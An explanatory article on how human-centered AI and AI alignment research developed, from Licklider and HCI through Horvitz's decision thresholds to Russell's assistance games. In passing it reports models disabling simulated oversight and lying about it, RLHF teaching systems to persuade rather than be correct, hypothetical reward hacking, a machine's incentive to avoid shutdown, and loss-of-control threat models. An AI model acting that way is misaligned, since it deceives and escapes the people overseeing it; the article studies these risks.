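# Human-centered AI and AI alignment: how two movements grew up apart and began to meet

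## Human-centered AI, AI alignment and the fields behind them

Human-centered AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that aims to strengthen human abilities and keep people in control of the systems they use. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. For most of their history, different researchers worked on the two, even though the ideas sound alike. Human-centered AI drew mainly on human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems around them. Alignment developed among people who worried about what AI might do once it became too capable for anyone to stop.

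Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to assign nurses to shifts, book operating rooms and rearrange appointments when a surgeon falls ill. An HCI researcher would ask whether the staff understand the assistant's changes, can correct them, and are better off with the assistant. An alignment researcher would ask what objective the assistant has learned, and what it would do to achieve that objective if it became far more capable.

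An assistant could do well on one set of questions and badly on the other. Nurses might find it clear, easy to overrule and a relief from paperwork, even though it favours short routine operations because those improve the waiting-time figures it learned to optimise. Or it might have learned the objective the hospital's board intended, but present its changes so poorly that a charge nurse spends the first hour of every shift repairing them.

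### HCI and human-centered AI

HCI developed alongside the personal computer. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) recounts that engineers in the 1980s built computers mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else, and that human-centered design arose to correct this. The University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?* quotes a 1992 definition from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, which says the field deals with the "design, evaluation and implementation of interactive computer systems for human use". A later ACM curriculum page, *HCI*, adds that anyone who designs for people has to consider cultural, social and organisational matters as well as perception and thought.

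HCI researchers can observe directly whether a design succeeds. They usually recruit people who will really use the system, give them realistic tasks, record how long they take and how many mistakes they make, then change the design and test again. At the hospital, a researcher might plant an error in the schedule, with one anaesthetist booked into two rooms, and see whether the charge nurse notices and how long the repair takes. A bad interface can do serious harm. Investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly blamed the design of the controls. HCI began with the quantitative habits of engineering. It also uses interviews and other interpretive methods, but these won acceptance only after deliberate advocacy, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI*.

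Human-centered AI applies this outlook to systems that learn. Xu, who published one of the earliest frameworks in 2019, points out that older software follows fixed rules and waits for a command, whereas an AI system gives uncertain outputs, may change its behaviour over time and can act on its own initiative. Designers therefore have to decide who makes the final decision, as well as make the interface clear. For Xu, a human-centered system makes people more capable without replacing them, and leaves them with final authority even when the AI works somewhat like a colleague.

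Researchers still disagree about what "human-centered AI" means. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues complained in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the term had no clear definition, and more definitions have appeared since. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) presents several of them. The computer scientist Mark Riedl says designers must remember that an algorithm is one part of a larger system that includes humans. Xu's definition combines ethics, technology that reflects human intelligence, and attention to whether people can understand and use the result. James Landay, an HCI researcher at Stanford, asks that a system serve its users, their communities and society at large. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) collected 81 definitions, extracted 78 attributes from them and reduced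 those to 26, which range from human factors to empathy.

The hospital's supplier could exploit this looseness by calling the assistant human-centered because nurses helped design it, because it explains its changes, or because someone audited it for bias. Each claim would match somebody's definition. The looseness probably helped the name spread, but a buyer learns very little from "human-centered" alone, and anyone comparing the approach with alignment has to say which version they mean.

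### AI alignment and AI risk research

The idea of alignment is older than its name. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should first make sure it is the purpose "which we really desire". In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) treat this warning as the start of the subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

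That last clause is difficult to apply because the hospital's managers want less overtime, the nurses want predictable weeks and the patients want short waits. Even if the assistant answers to a single manager, it could follow several different things about that manager. Shen and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguish six, which apply to the hospital roughly as follows.

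| What the assistant follows | At the hospital | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It does what the manager says: cut overtime | It leaves the night shift short, because the instruction omitted everything else the manager cares about |
| Intentions | It does what the manager meant | The manager may be misinformed, or may intend something harmful |
| Preferences shown in behaviour | It infers what the manager wants from past choices | Years of reluctantly approved double shifts look like a liking for double shifts |
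| Informed desires | It does what the manager would want if rational and well informed | Someone has to decide how to correct the choices that the manager actually made |
| Interests | It does what is objectively good for the manager | What is good for the manager may be bad for the nurses |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that | Someone has to choose the values, and someone has to choose who chooses |

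Gabriel considers values the best available target. Much practical work aims lower, at instructions or preferences, because those are easier to collect.

Developers who have settled on a goal can still miss it in two well-known ways. In goal misspecification, the objective they give the system only imperfectly represents the one they intend. If the hospital rewards its assistant for short recorded waits, the assistant may learn to delay entering patients in the record. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from training that looked sound. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which in training was indistinguishable from learning to collect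 the coin. A hospital assistant trained during a quiet year could make a similar mistake during an epidemic.

So an alignment researcher considers a system successful if it pursues the intended goal in situations unlike its training, and would still do so if it became more capable. Nurses being satisfied with a system for a month is weak evidence that it meets this standard.

AI risk research is work on preventing catastrophic harm or loss of control from very capable AI. Most of the literature calls it "AI safety", but that name could also cover a hospital's checks on its infusion pumps. AI risk research includes much alignment research, but the two are not the same. A system that helps a user make a biological weapon is a concern for AI risk research even though it does what its user intends. The assistant that manipulates the waiting times is misaligned, but it doesn't threaten anyone's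 survival.

The scenario that most distinguishes this community is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this. The systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would need a tendency to use those capabilities that way, whether from misalignment or because someone directed them to. And people would have to deploy them where they could do damage. An assistant that can run code, open accounts with cloud providers and write to other hospital systems has more opportunity to do damage than one that can only suggest a roster, so its objective matters more.

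Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory results narrow the disagreement only a little. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but because the instruction was so strongly worded, it is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour would arise in ordinary use.

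AI risk researchers try to prevent catastrophes, and user studies cannot observe a catastrophe that was prevented. They therefore depend on stress tests of present models and arguments about future ones, a kind of evidence that HCI researchers never had to rely on.

### Where AI ethics research fits

People often confuse a third community, AI ethics, with these two. AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems do to people and groups now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. At the hospital, they might ask whether the assistant gives worse appointments to patients who have missed earlier ones, often because they cannot get time off work. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite a similar case, a health algorithm already in use that referred too few Black patients for care.

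Researchers in AI ethics and AI risk have argued publicly for years, mostly over priorities. Critics of AI risk research say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Those on the engineering side complain that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) say that one side treats alignment as a problem of control and the other as a problem of justice. They also found that 83.1% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 were between researchers in the same camp.

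Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, and found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of the ethics papers but in just 11% of the safety ones. Part of this gap arises because the study defines ethics research by its concern with harm to people and groups. The figure for automated metrics is more informative, because the definition of safety research doesn't rule out experiments with people.

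These numbers are not evidence about HCI, because neither study includes an HCI conference. Human-centered AI, which draws on HCI, and alignment, which draws on AI risk research, grew up apart with less conflict than there was between AI ethics and AI risk research. AI ethics research has a secondary part in their history. It overlaps with HCI and supplied much of the concern with fairness and accountability that many definitions of human-centered AI include. Its dispute with AI risk research is the one outsiders tend to have heard of.

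### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is common ground between the fields. It trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, for cases where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by scoring each clip. If clips A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty, much as chess ratings predict who will win. The system then learns by trial and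 error to get high scores from the reward model, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Because the reward model supplies most of the feedback, people had to judge less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. With a language model, the person compares two written answers instead of two clips. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the name now loosely covers several related methods, including some that skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly.

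If the hospital trained its assistant this way, nurses would compare pairs of draft rosters. The assistant would learn to produce rosters that nurses prefer when they look at them, but those rosters may not work in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. An alignment researcher will recognise this as goal misspecification. An HCI researcher is more likely to ask what the nurses could see, how long they had and what they would have said if asked for more than a choice between A and B. Bo and colleagues object that RLHF treats the human as a training signal instead of the subject of research.

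### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener warns about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not really want |
| 1983 | Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell popularise the name of HCI with *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* |
| 1986 | Donald Norman argues for designing computers around their users |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings the risk of uncontrollable AI to a wide readership |
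| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turns such worries into a technical research agenda |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues scale up learning from human preferences |
| 2018 | Stanford University starts its institute for human-centered AI |
| 2019 | Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* proposes machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are |
| 2020 | The HCI researcher Ben Shneiderman publishes a framework for combining high automation with high human control |
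| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF |
| 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
| 2024 | Shen and colleagues propose "bidirectional" alignment, which covers how people adapt to AI as well as how AI fits people |
| 2026 | Bo and colleagues survey 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and find broad agreement that research with human subjects is valuable but less enthusiasm for it among the technical ones |

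## 1960–2010: Augmenting people or building autonomous agents

When computers still filled rooms, computer scientists were already divided over whether to strengthen people or replace them. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted a close partnership between people and computers. For part of 1957 he logged his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, then needed only seconds to see what they showed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) admitted that one person was a poor sample, but most of what filled his day was clerical work that a machine could do better.

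Under his plan, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations no programmer had foreseen. The computer would run the models, test them against data, draw the graphs and sometimes suggest a course of action. All this had to happen at the speed of conversation, because a general who waited a week for a programmer and a computer to analyse a battle would get the answer too late to use it.

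Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where people were left with the jobs the machine couldn't do. The charge nurse who spends the first hour of every shift correcting the hospital assistant's roster is doing one of those leftover jobs.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines would eventually out-think them. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines might do significant military thinking alone by 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His paper, one of the founding texts of augmentation, appeared in the same year as Norbert Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose. It describes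 augmentation as a "fairly long interim". Licklider thought those years would be the most exciting in intellectual history, but he didn't discuss how people would stay in charge afterwards.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more interested in making people themselves more capable. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as a single system, so a faster machine might achieve little if its user kept the old methods. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and compared the scrawl with ordinary handwriting. If pencils had always been that heavy, people would have written less, and perhaps thought differently. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), a later version of the report, defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach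 a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on a screen. Villa and El Ali (2026) note in *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* that researchers now working on exoskeletons and wearable sensors also trace their field to Licklider and Engelbart.

### Cooley's human-centred systems and Norman's user-centered design

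In Europe the phrase "human-centred" came out of a labour dispute. Mike Cooley was an aircraft parts designer and leading trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer. In 1976, facing job losses, the company's shop stewards published a plan for socially useful products that the workforce could make instead of weapons. Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?* (1980) argued that computer-aided design and automatic machine tools were separating the planning of work from its execution. Skilled workers knew things they could not fully put into words. An engineer could try to transfer that knowledge to a machine, or build a machine that still depended on the worker having it. Cooley favoured remote-controlled devices that reproduced an operator's movements over robots that replaced the operator. In the late 1980s the European Community's ESPRIT research programme, which also funded AI, paid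 for a project to build manufacturing systems based on this approach.

The American tradition that Xu takes as the origin of human-centered design was less political. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California San Diego, edited *User Centered System Design* with Stephen Draper in 1986. Norman described two gaps that a good design narrows. The user has to work out which actions will achieve a goal, and then work out from the display whether they did. At the hospital, Norman's approach would show that nurses cannot tell why the assistant moved an operation. Cooley would have asked whether any nurse still knew how to make a roster after five years with the assistant, and who had decided that this didn't matter. Later definitions of human-centered AI draw on both concerns, which is one reason they vary so much.

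### How AI and HCI drifted apart

In 1962 Licklider took charge of computing research at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He funded Engelbart, but he also began a period of generous support for AI. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which worked on AI and on letting many users share one computer, received $14 million for 1963 and over $20 million a year by the late 1960s. These figures, in 2009 dollars, come from Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who had spent much of his career in AI groups and wondered why the two fields had so little to do with each other.

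In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) puts much of the blame on AI researchers' expectations. In 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Anyone who believed that had little reason to improve command names and screen layouts, because the machine would soon solve such problems itself.

The fields also had different ideas of intelligence. Most of AI's founders were mathematicians or logicians and worked on theorems, chess and other problems with a few exact rules and objects. HCI drew on psychology and dealt with people who were vague, distracted and inconsistent. Its researchers held that nobody could design a complex interface from formal rules alone, and that designers had to test it on people early and often.

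AI needed expensive computers, and its main sponsors were governments, which could wait decades for results. By contrast, the branch of HCI that Grudin describes concentrated on products about to reach a mass market, whose users could stop using them.

The two fields also competed for money and students, and Grudin found that one tended to do well when the other did badly. In 1960, after early AI programs disappointed, managers at an MIT laboratory looked for new uses for their large computers. They gave computer time to Ivan Sutherland, a graduate student who built Sketchpad, the first graphical user interface. A hostile British report of 1973 nearly ended AI funding in the United Kingdom, and ARPA closed its large speech-understanding programme in 1975. During the following decade, several major HCI laboratories opened, and in 1982 HCI researchers founded SIGCHI, their main professional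 group.

AI recovered in the 1980s, when Japan's "Fifth Generation" computing project alarmed Western governments. By 1988 the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative was spending $400 million a year. One industry consortium rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise a tenfold rise in productivity. The Pentagon cut the funding after its promised autonomous vehicle, pilot's assistant and battle-management system failed to appear. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from at least 4,000 in the late 1980s to under 2,000 in 1991, while many computer science departments were hiring their first HCI staff.

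The pattern is suggestive, but the two fields' fortunes did not always move in opposite directions. HCI also grew during the AI boom of the 1980s, because Apple's Macintosh made graphical interfaces a commercial success and drew computer scientists into the field. In the early 1990s, a lean period for AI, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) still redirected much of its Human Interaction Program's budget to AI topics, and a programme manager told Grudin he was proudest of doubling the money for natural language research. Competition for funds explains some of the ill feeling, but differences in goals and methods probably did more to keep the two groups apart.

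Terry Winograd began in artificial intelligence and later moved to the human-centered side. He became famous around 1970 for a program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which attacked the "rationalistic" assumption that understanding consists of manipulating explicit representations of the world. John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, replied in *Winograd's vagueness* (McCarthy, 1986) that he would have defended the rationalistic approach against the book if Winograd himself had "bothered to present some of the attack". He did allow that some of the book's examples caused trouble for existing logical methods. Winograd later told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that he had stopped assuming he was modelling human thought and begun to treat people "not as cognitive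 engines, but as beings with needs".

Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues (2008), in *Usable Artificial Intelligence*, quote Winograd's observation that people often describe the AI and HCI communities as having "opposing views of how humans and computers should interact". In *Shifting Viewpoints* (2006), Winograd argued that a deeper divide ran through both fields. Rationalistic researchers build a formal model of a problem and compute with it, while designers expect the model to be incomplete and learn by trying things out with people. This distinction accounts for some cases better than Grudin's account does, because an HCI researcher can model users mechanically and an AI researcher can work by tinkering and testing.

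By the end of this period, HCI researchers thought AI was unreliable, and AI researchers thought interfaces were cosmetic. Lieberman (2009), who worked in both fields, calls both beliefs unjustified. That seems too generous to 1980s AI, whose language-understanding products mostly failed in the market. The two fields' estrangement came from money, methods and a record of missed forecasts, not from fears about powerful AI, and it was in place before AI risk research had a community of its own.

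### The 1997 debates between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated the two approaches publicly twice, at a conference on intelligent interfaces and at HCI's main conference. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for systems in which people point at visible objects, make quick and reversible changes, and see the result at once. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and act on the user's behalf without waiting for a command. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

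Shneiderman's most persuasive evidence was a chart. His group had plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases were far over the limit. The chart also showed unexpected lines of dots, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. A person who can see all the data can notice patterns like this one, which nobody had thought to look for and nobody could therefore have told an agent to find.

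His other main argument was that someone who understands a system and can predict its behavior can take responsibility for the outcome, whereas talk of "intelligent" agents encourages people to blame the computer. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, he said that operators who are unsure what automation will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it would have helped.

Maes argued that direct manipulation had suited an earlier kind of computing, in which a trained user put every file in its place and nothing moved unless the user moved it. The World Wide Web was vast, unstructured and always changing, and most of its users had no training. Adding more sliders and buttons would not help them. People with too much to do delegate even tasks they could do well themselves. Maes said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. One of her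 group's systems sold second-hand goods for users, who set the limits and left the haggling to the system. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months, and then forget about it.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that agents complemented direct manipulation, and that users had to understand an agent and be able to bypass it. She said that Shneiderman's film-search program could include an agent that highlighted films the user might like. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. He compared it to a car engine, which adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver having to know.

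Part of the remaining disagreement came from the cases each had in mind. Shneiderman worked with professionals and well-organised data. Maes chose tasks where errors would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. If an agent recommends a dull web page, the user loses a few seconds. Her argument for delegation is therefore strong for films and CDs, but extending it to operating rooms would require evidence about errors. Neither speaker had tested the two approaches against each other, and Shneiderman ended by pleading for studies that would.

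Shneiderman also predicted that human-like interfaces had no future, but the success of chatbots has proved him wrong. His worry about responsibility has held up better. He later described the dispute with Maes as one about control in *Human-Centered AI*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, and the dispute led to the framework he published in 2020.

### Horvitz's rule for when a system should act

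Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought the two camps should combine their methods. His 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for systems in which either the person or the software may take the next step. He illustrated them with LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened, estimated whether the user would want to arrange a meeting, and offered to fill in the calendar.

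| Principle | In practice |
|---|---|
| Provide automation of real value | LookOut finds the date in a message and drafts the appointment, which saves several steps |
| Consider uncertainty about the user's goals | It estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something |
| Consider the user's attention when timing a service | It waits while the user reads, and waits longer for longer messages |
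| Choose actions by their costs, benefits and uncertainties | It acts only when acting has a higher expected value than waiting |
| Use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties | It asks when it is unsure, if the answer is worth the interruption |
| Let users start and stop the service directly | A click summons it, and "go away" dismisses it |
| Minimise the cost of poor guesses | If the user ignores its question, it apologises and disappears |
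| Match precision to uncertainty | If it can't identify the day, it shows the likely week |
| Let users refine the result | The user can edit the draft appointment before saving it |
| Behave in socially appropriate ways | Horvitz's model was a courteous butler |
| Remember recent interactions | The user can refer back to something the two have just dealt with |
| Keep learning by observation | It notes which messages led the user to open the calendar, and retrains on them |

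The fourth principle can be stated precisely. Let p be the probability that the user has a particular goal, given evidence such as the words in the message. LookOut estimated p with a text classifier that Horvitz's team initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Each of the four possible outcomes has a value to the user between 0 and 1. The numbers here are only an example.

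| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | 1 | 0.2 |
| System waits | 0.6 | 1 |

Waiting is worth 0.6 even when the user does want a meeting, because the user can still open the calendar by hand. Acting on a wrong guess is worth only 0.2, because an unwanted window has just covered the message. The expected value of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

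Value of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2

Value of waiting = p × 0.6 + (1 − p) × 1

The threshold p* is the probability at which the two are equal. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p* × (1 − 0.6) = (1 − p*) × (1 − 0.2). Call the first bracket B, the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and the last one C, the cost of acting when the user doesn't. Then

p* = C / (B + C) = 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

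The system should act if it is more than about 67% sure that action is needed, and otherwise wait. Being more likely right than wrong isn't enough, because in this example a needless action is twice as bad as a needless wait.

The threshold depends on the situation. An interruption does more harm if the user is concentrating hard on something else, and reducing its value from 0.2 to 0 raises the threshold to about 0.71. If the user is in a great hurry, waiting does more harm, and reducing the value of a missed opportunity from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.5.

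Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. A question is less annoying than a wrong action but less useful than a right one. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 if the user has the goal and 0.8 if not. By the same calculation, the system should do nothing when the probability that the user has the goal is below about 44%, ask when it is between 44% and 80%, and act without asking when it is above 80%. At 67%, where acting and doing nothing were equally good, asking is better than either.

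This partly settles the argument between Shneiderman and Maes by showing when each is right. If mistakes do little harm and help is valuable, the threshold is low and an agent should take the initiative. The person should stay in control when mistakes are serious, because the threshold then approaches certainty.

But the calculation depends on accurate inputs. If the classifier is overconfident, the system will act when it should have asked. Somebody also has to choose the four values. LookOut let users adjust them, but the formula includes only what an outcome is worth to the user. If the hospital assistant wrongly moves an operation, much of the harm is to a patient who never used the system. Horvitz studied when users were ready for an offer of help, but the paper reports no experiment comparing how well people scheduled meetings with and without LookOut.

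The rule is also an early example of a machine treating what a person wants as uncertain, an idea that Stuart Russell later put at the centre of his proposal for safe AI. LookOut's uncertainty was very narrow, because it already had a list of possible goals and a value for every outcome, and only had to estimate whether one goal applied.

### Human-centered computing in the 2000s

During the 2000s the NSF used the name "human-centered computing" for a funding programme that covered HCI and research on how people and organisations use technology. This gave the field a stable source of money under a name close to the one it would later use for AI. It also preserved the field's old separation from AI, which the same part of the foundation was funding by 2007 through a different programme called "robust intelligence".

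Grudin nevertheless thought in 2009 that the fields were about to converge. Machine learning could now run on ordinary computers, so HCI researchers could use it and AI researchers had to care about ordinary users. He saw exaggerated claims about AI as the main obstacle, and he included the latest forecasts of machines far more intelligent than people among them. He cited a study that year by the main American association of AI researchers, which had found almost unanimous agreement that no such machine would arrive soon. By then, a small group of people outside both fields had spent about a decade working out what would happen if one were built.

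## 2000–2019: AI risk research and Russell's human-compatible AI

This group had gathered around the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer with no university post, and Brian and Sabine Atkins started in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised within three years that giving such a machine human values would be a problem in itself, and most of the research shifted to that problem.

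Norbert Wiener had seen the problem 40 years earlier. Much of his argument was about speed, though people usually quote his warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that machines work faster than the people watching them, so criticism may come long after it could have helped. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner realised that it should have stopped six months earlier. An HCI researcher could probably save the bottle factory by giving the owner a better display, but a display wouldn't help if a machine finished acting before anyone could read it.

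Yudkowsky and his colleagues combined this with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would then find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to prevent a catastrophe from this "intelligence explosion". If Good was right, HCI's habit of building something, watching it fail and fixing it would not work, because people might not get a chance to fix the first serious failure.

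The machine would therefore need the right goal from the start. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises it, the machine would predict what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wished to be, and it would look for the wishes that converged. The human in this proposal is an idealised version of the whole species, not a person designers could recruit for a usability test. LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning and AI, became the main meeting place for people who took such questions seriously.

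Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to universities and the general public. One of its main points came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had observed that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone switches it off. Bostrom did not claim that a breakthrough was near. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that this hardly mattered, because the time to start depends on how long a solution will take. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he asked whether anyone would call it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066.

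### Puerto Rico and *Concrete Problems*

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought people worried about AI risk together with AI researchers from universities and companies at a meeting in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI beneficial as well as capable. The letter gave mainstream researchers a respectable way to work on the subject without first agreeing about superintelligence.

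The following year, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda that hardly relied on superintelligence. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its running example was a household cleaning robot. In the version given in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the robot might push its mop into an electrical outlet while looking for a quicker way to mop. The paper's five problems apply just as well to the hospital assistant.

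| Problem | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | The assistant shortens waits by filling every recovery bed, and leaves none for emergencies |
| Avoiding reward hacking | It delays entering patients in the record, so recorded waits fall |
| Scalable supervision | A senior surgeon can judge a schedule well, but has no time to judge hundreds a day |
| Safe exploration | It tries a night without an anaesthetist on call to learn what happens |
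| Distributional shift | It learned in a quiet year and now faces an epidemic |

*Concrete Problems* treats the human differently again, as a supervisor whose attention is scarce. The task is to get as much good behaviour as possible from a little supervision. One answer was learning from human preferences, which Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, scaled up a year later.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

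Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. He had co-written the textbook from which most AI students learn the subject, which made him a valuable recruit to AI risk research. His partners were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Griffiths is a psychologist and Dragan studies how robots and people interact, but none of the partners came from mainstream HCI.

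Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on global catastrophic risks, which recommended $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains that the funder knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was so focused on the risks of advanced AI. Russell already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency, but would not have announced a centre with that money alone. Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. In 2021 it renewed its support with a grant that now stands at $11,955,246 over five years.

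### Russell's three principles

Russell's target was what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this a mistake, despite all it has achieved. It makes sense to call people intelligent when their actions achieve their own objectives, but machines are supposed to achieve ours, and we can rarely write those down completely. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) replaces the standard model with three principles, which Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, repeats. In paraphrase they are:

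1. A machine should have no aim except to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It should start out unsure what those preferences are.
3. It should learn about them, in the end, from what people do.

A machine can follow the first principle without copying people's desires. A robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Under the third principle, machines learn what people prefer by watching them, but Russell also counts commands, requests, permissions, things people have made and even their failure to act as evidence.

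The second principle is the unusual one, because AI researchers had handled uncertainty about the state of the world since the 1980s but had mostly assumed that the objective was known. They had a mathematical reason for this. If a machine can never learn more about its objective, it can replace all the possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as well. The shortcut fails once people can supply further evidence about the objective, because the machine may then do better by waiting, asking or watching before it acts, as Horvitz's LookOut did.

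### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put these ideas into mathematics. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop, works out what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. The cooperative version, which Russell now calls an assistance game, makes the person and the machine two players on the same side. Its parts are:

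| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H, R | The two players, a human and a robot |
| S | The possible states of the world |
| A_H, A_R | The actions open to each player |
| T(s′ \| s, a_H, a_R) | The probability that state s′ follows state s after those two actions |
| θ, from a set Θ | The human's preferences, which only the human observes |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players |
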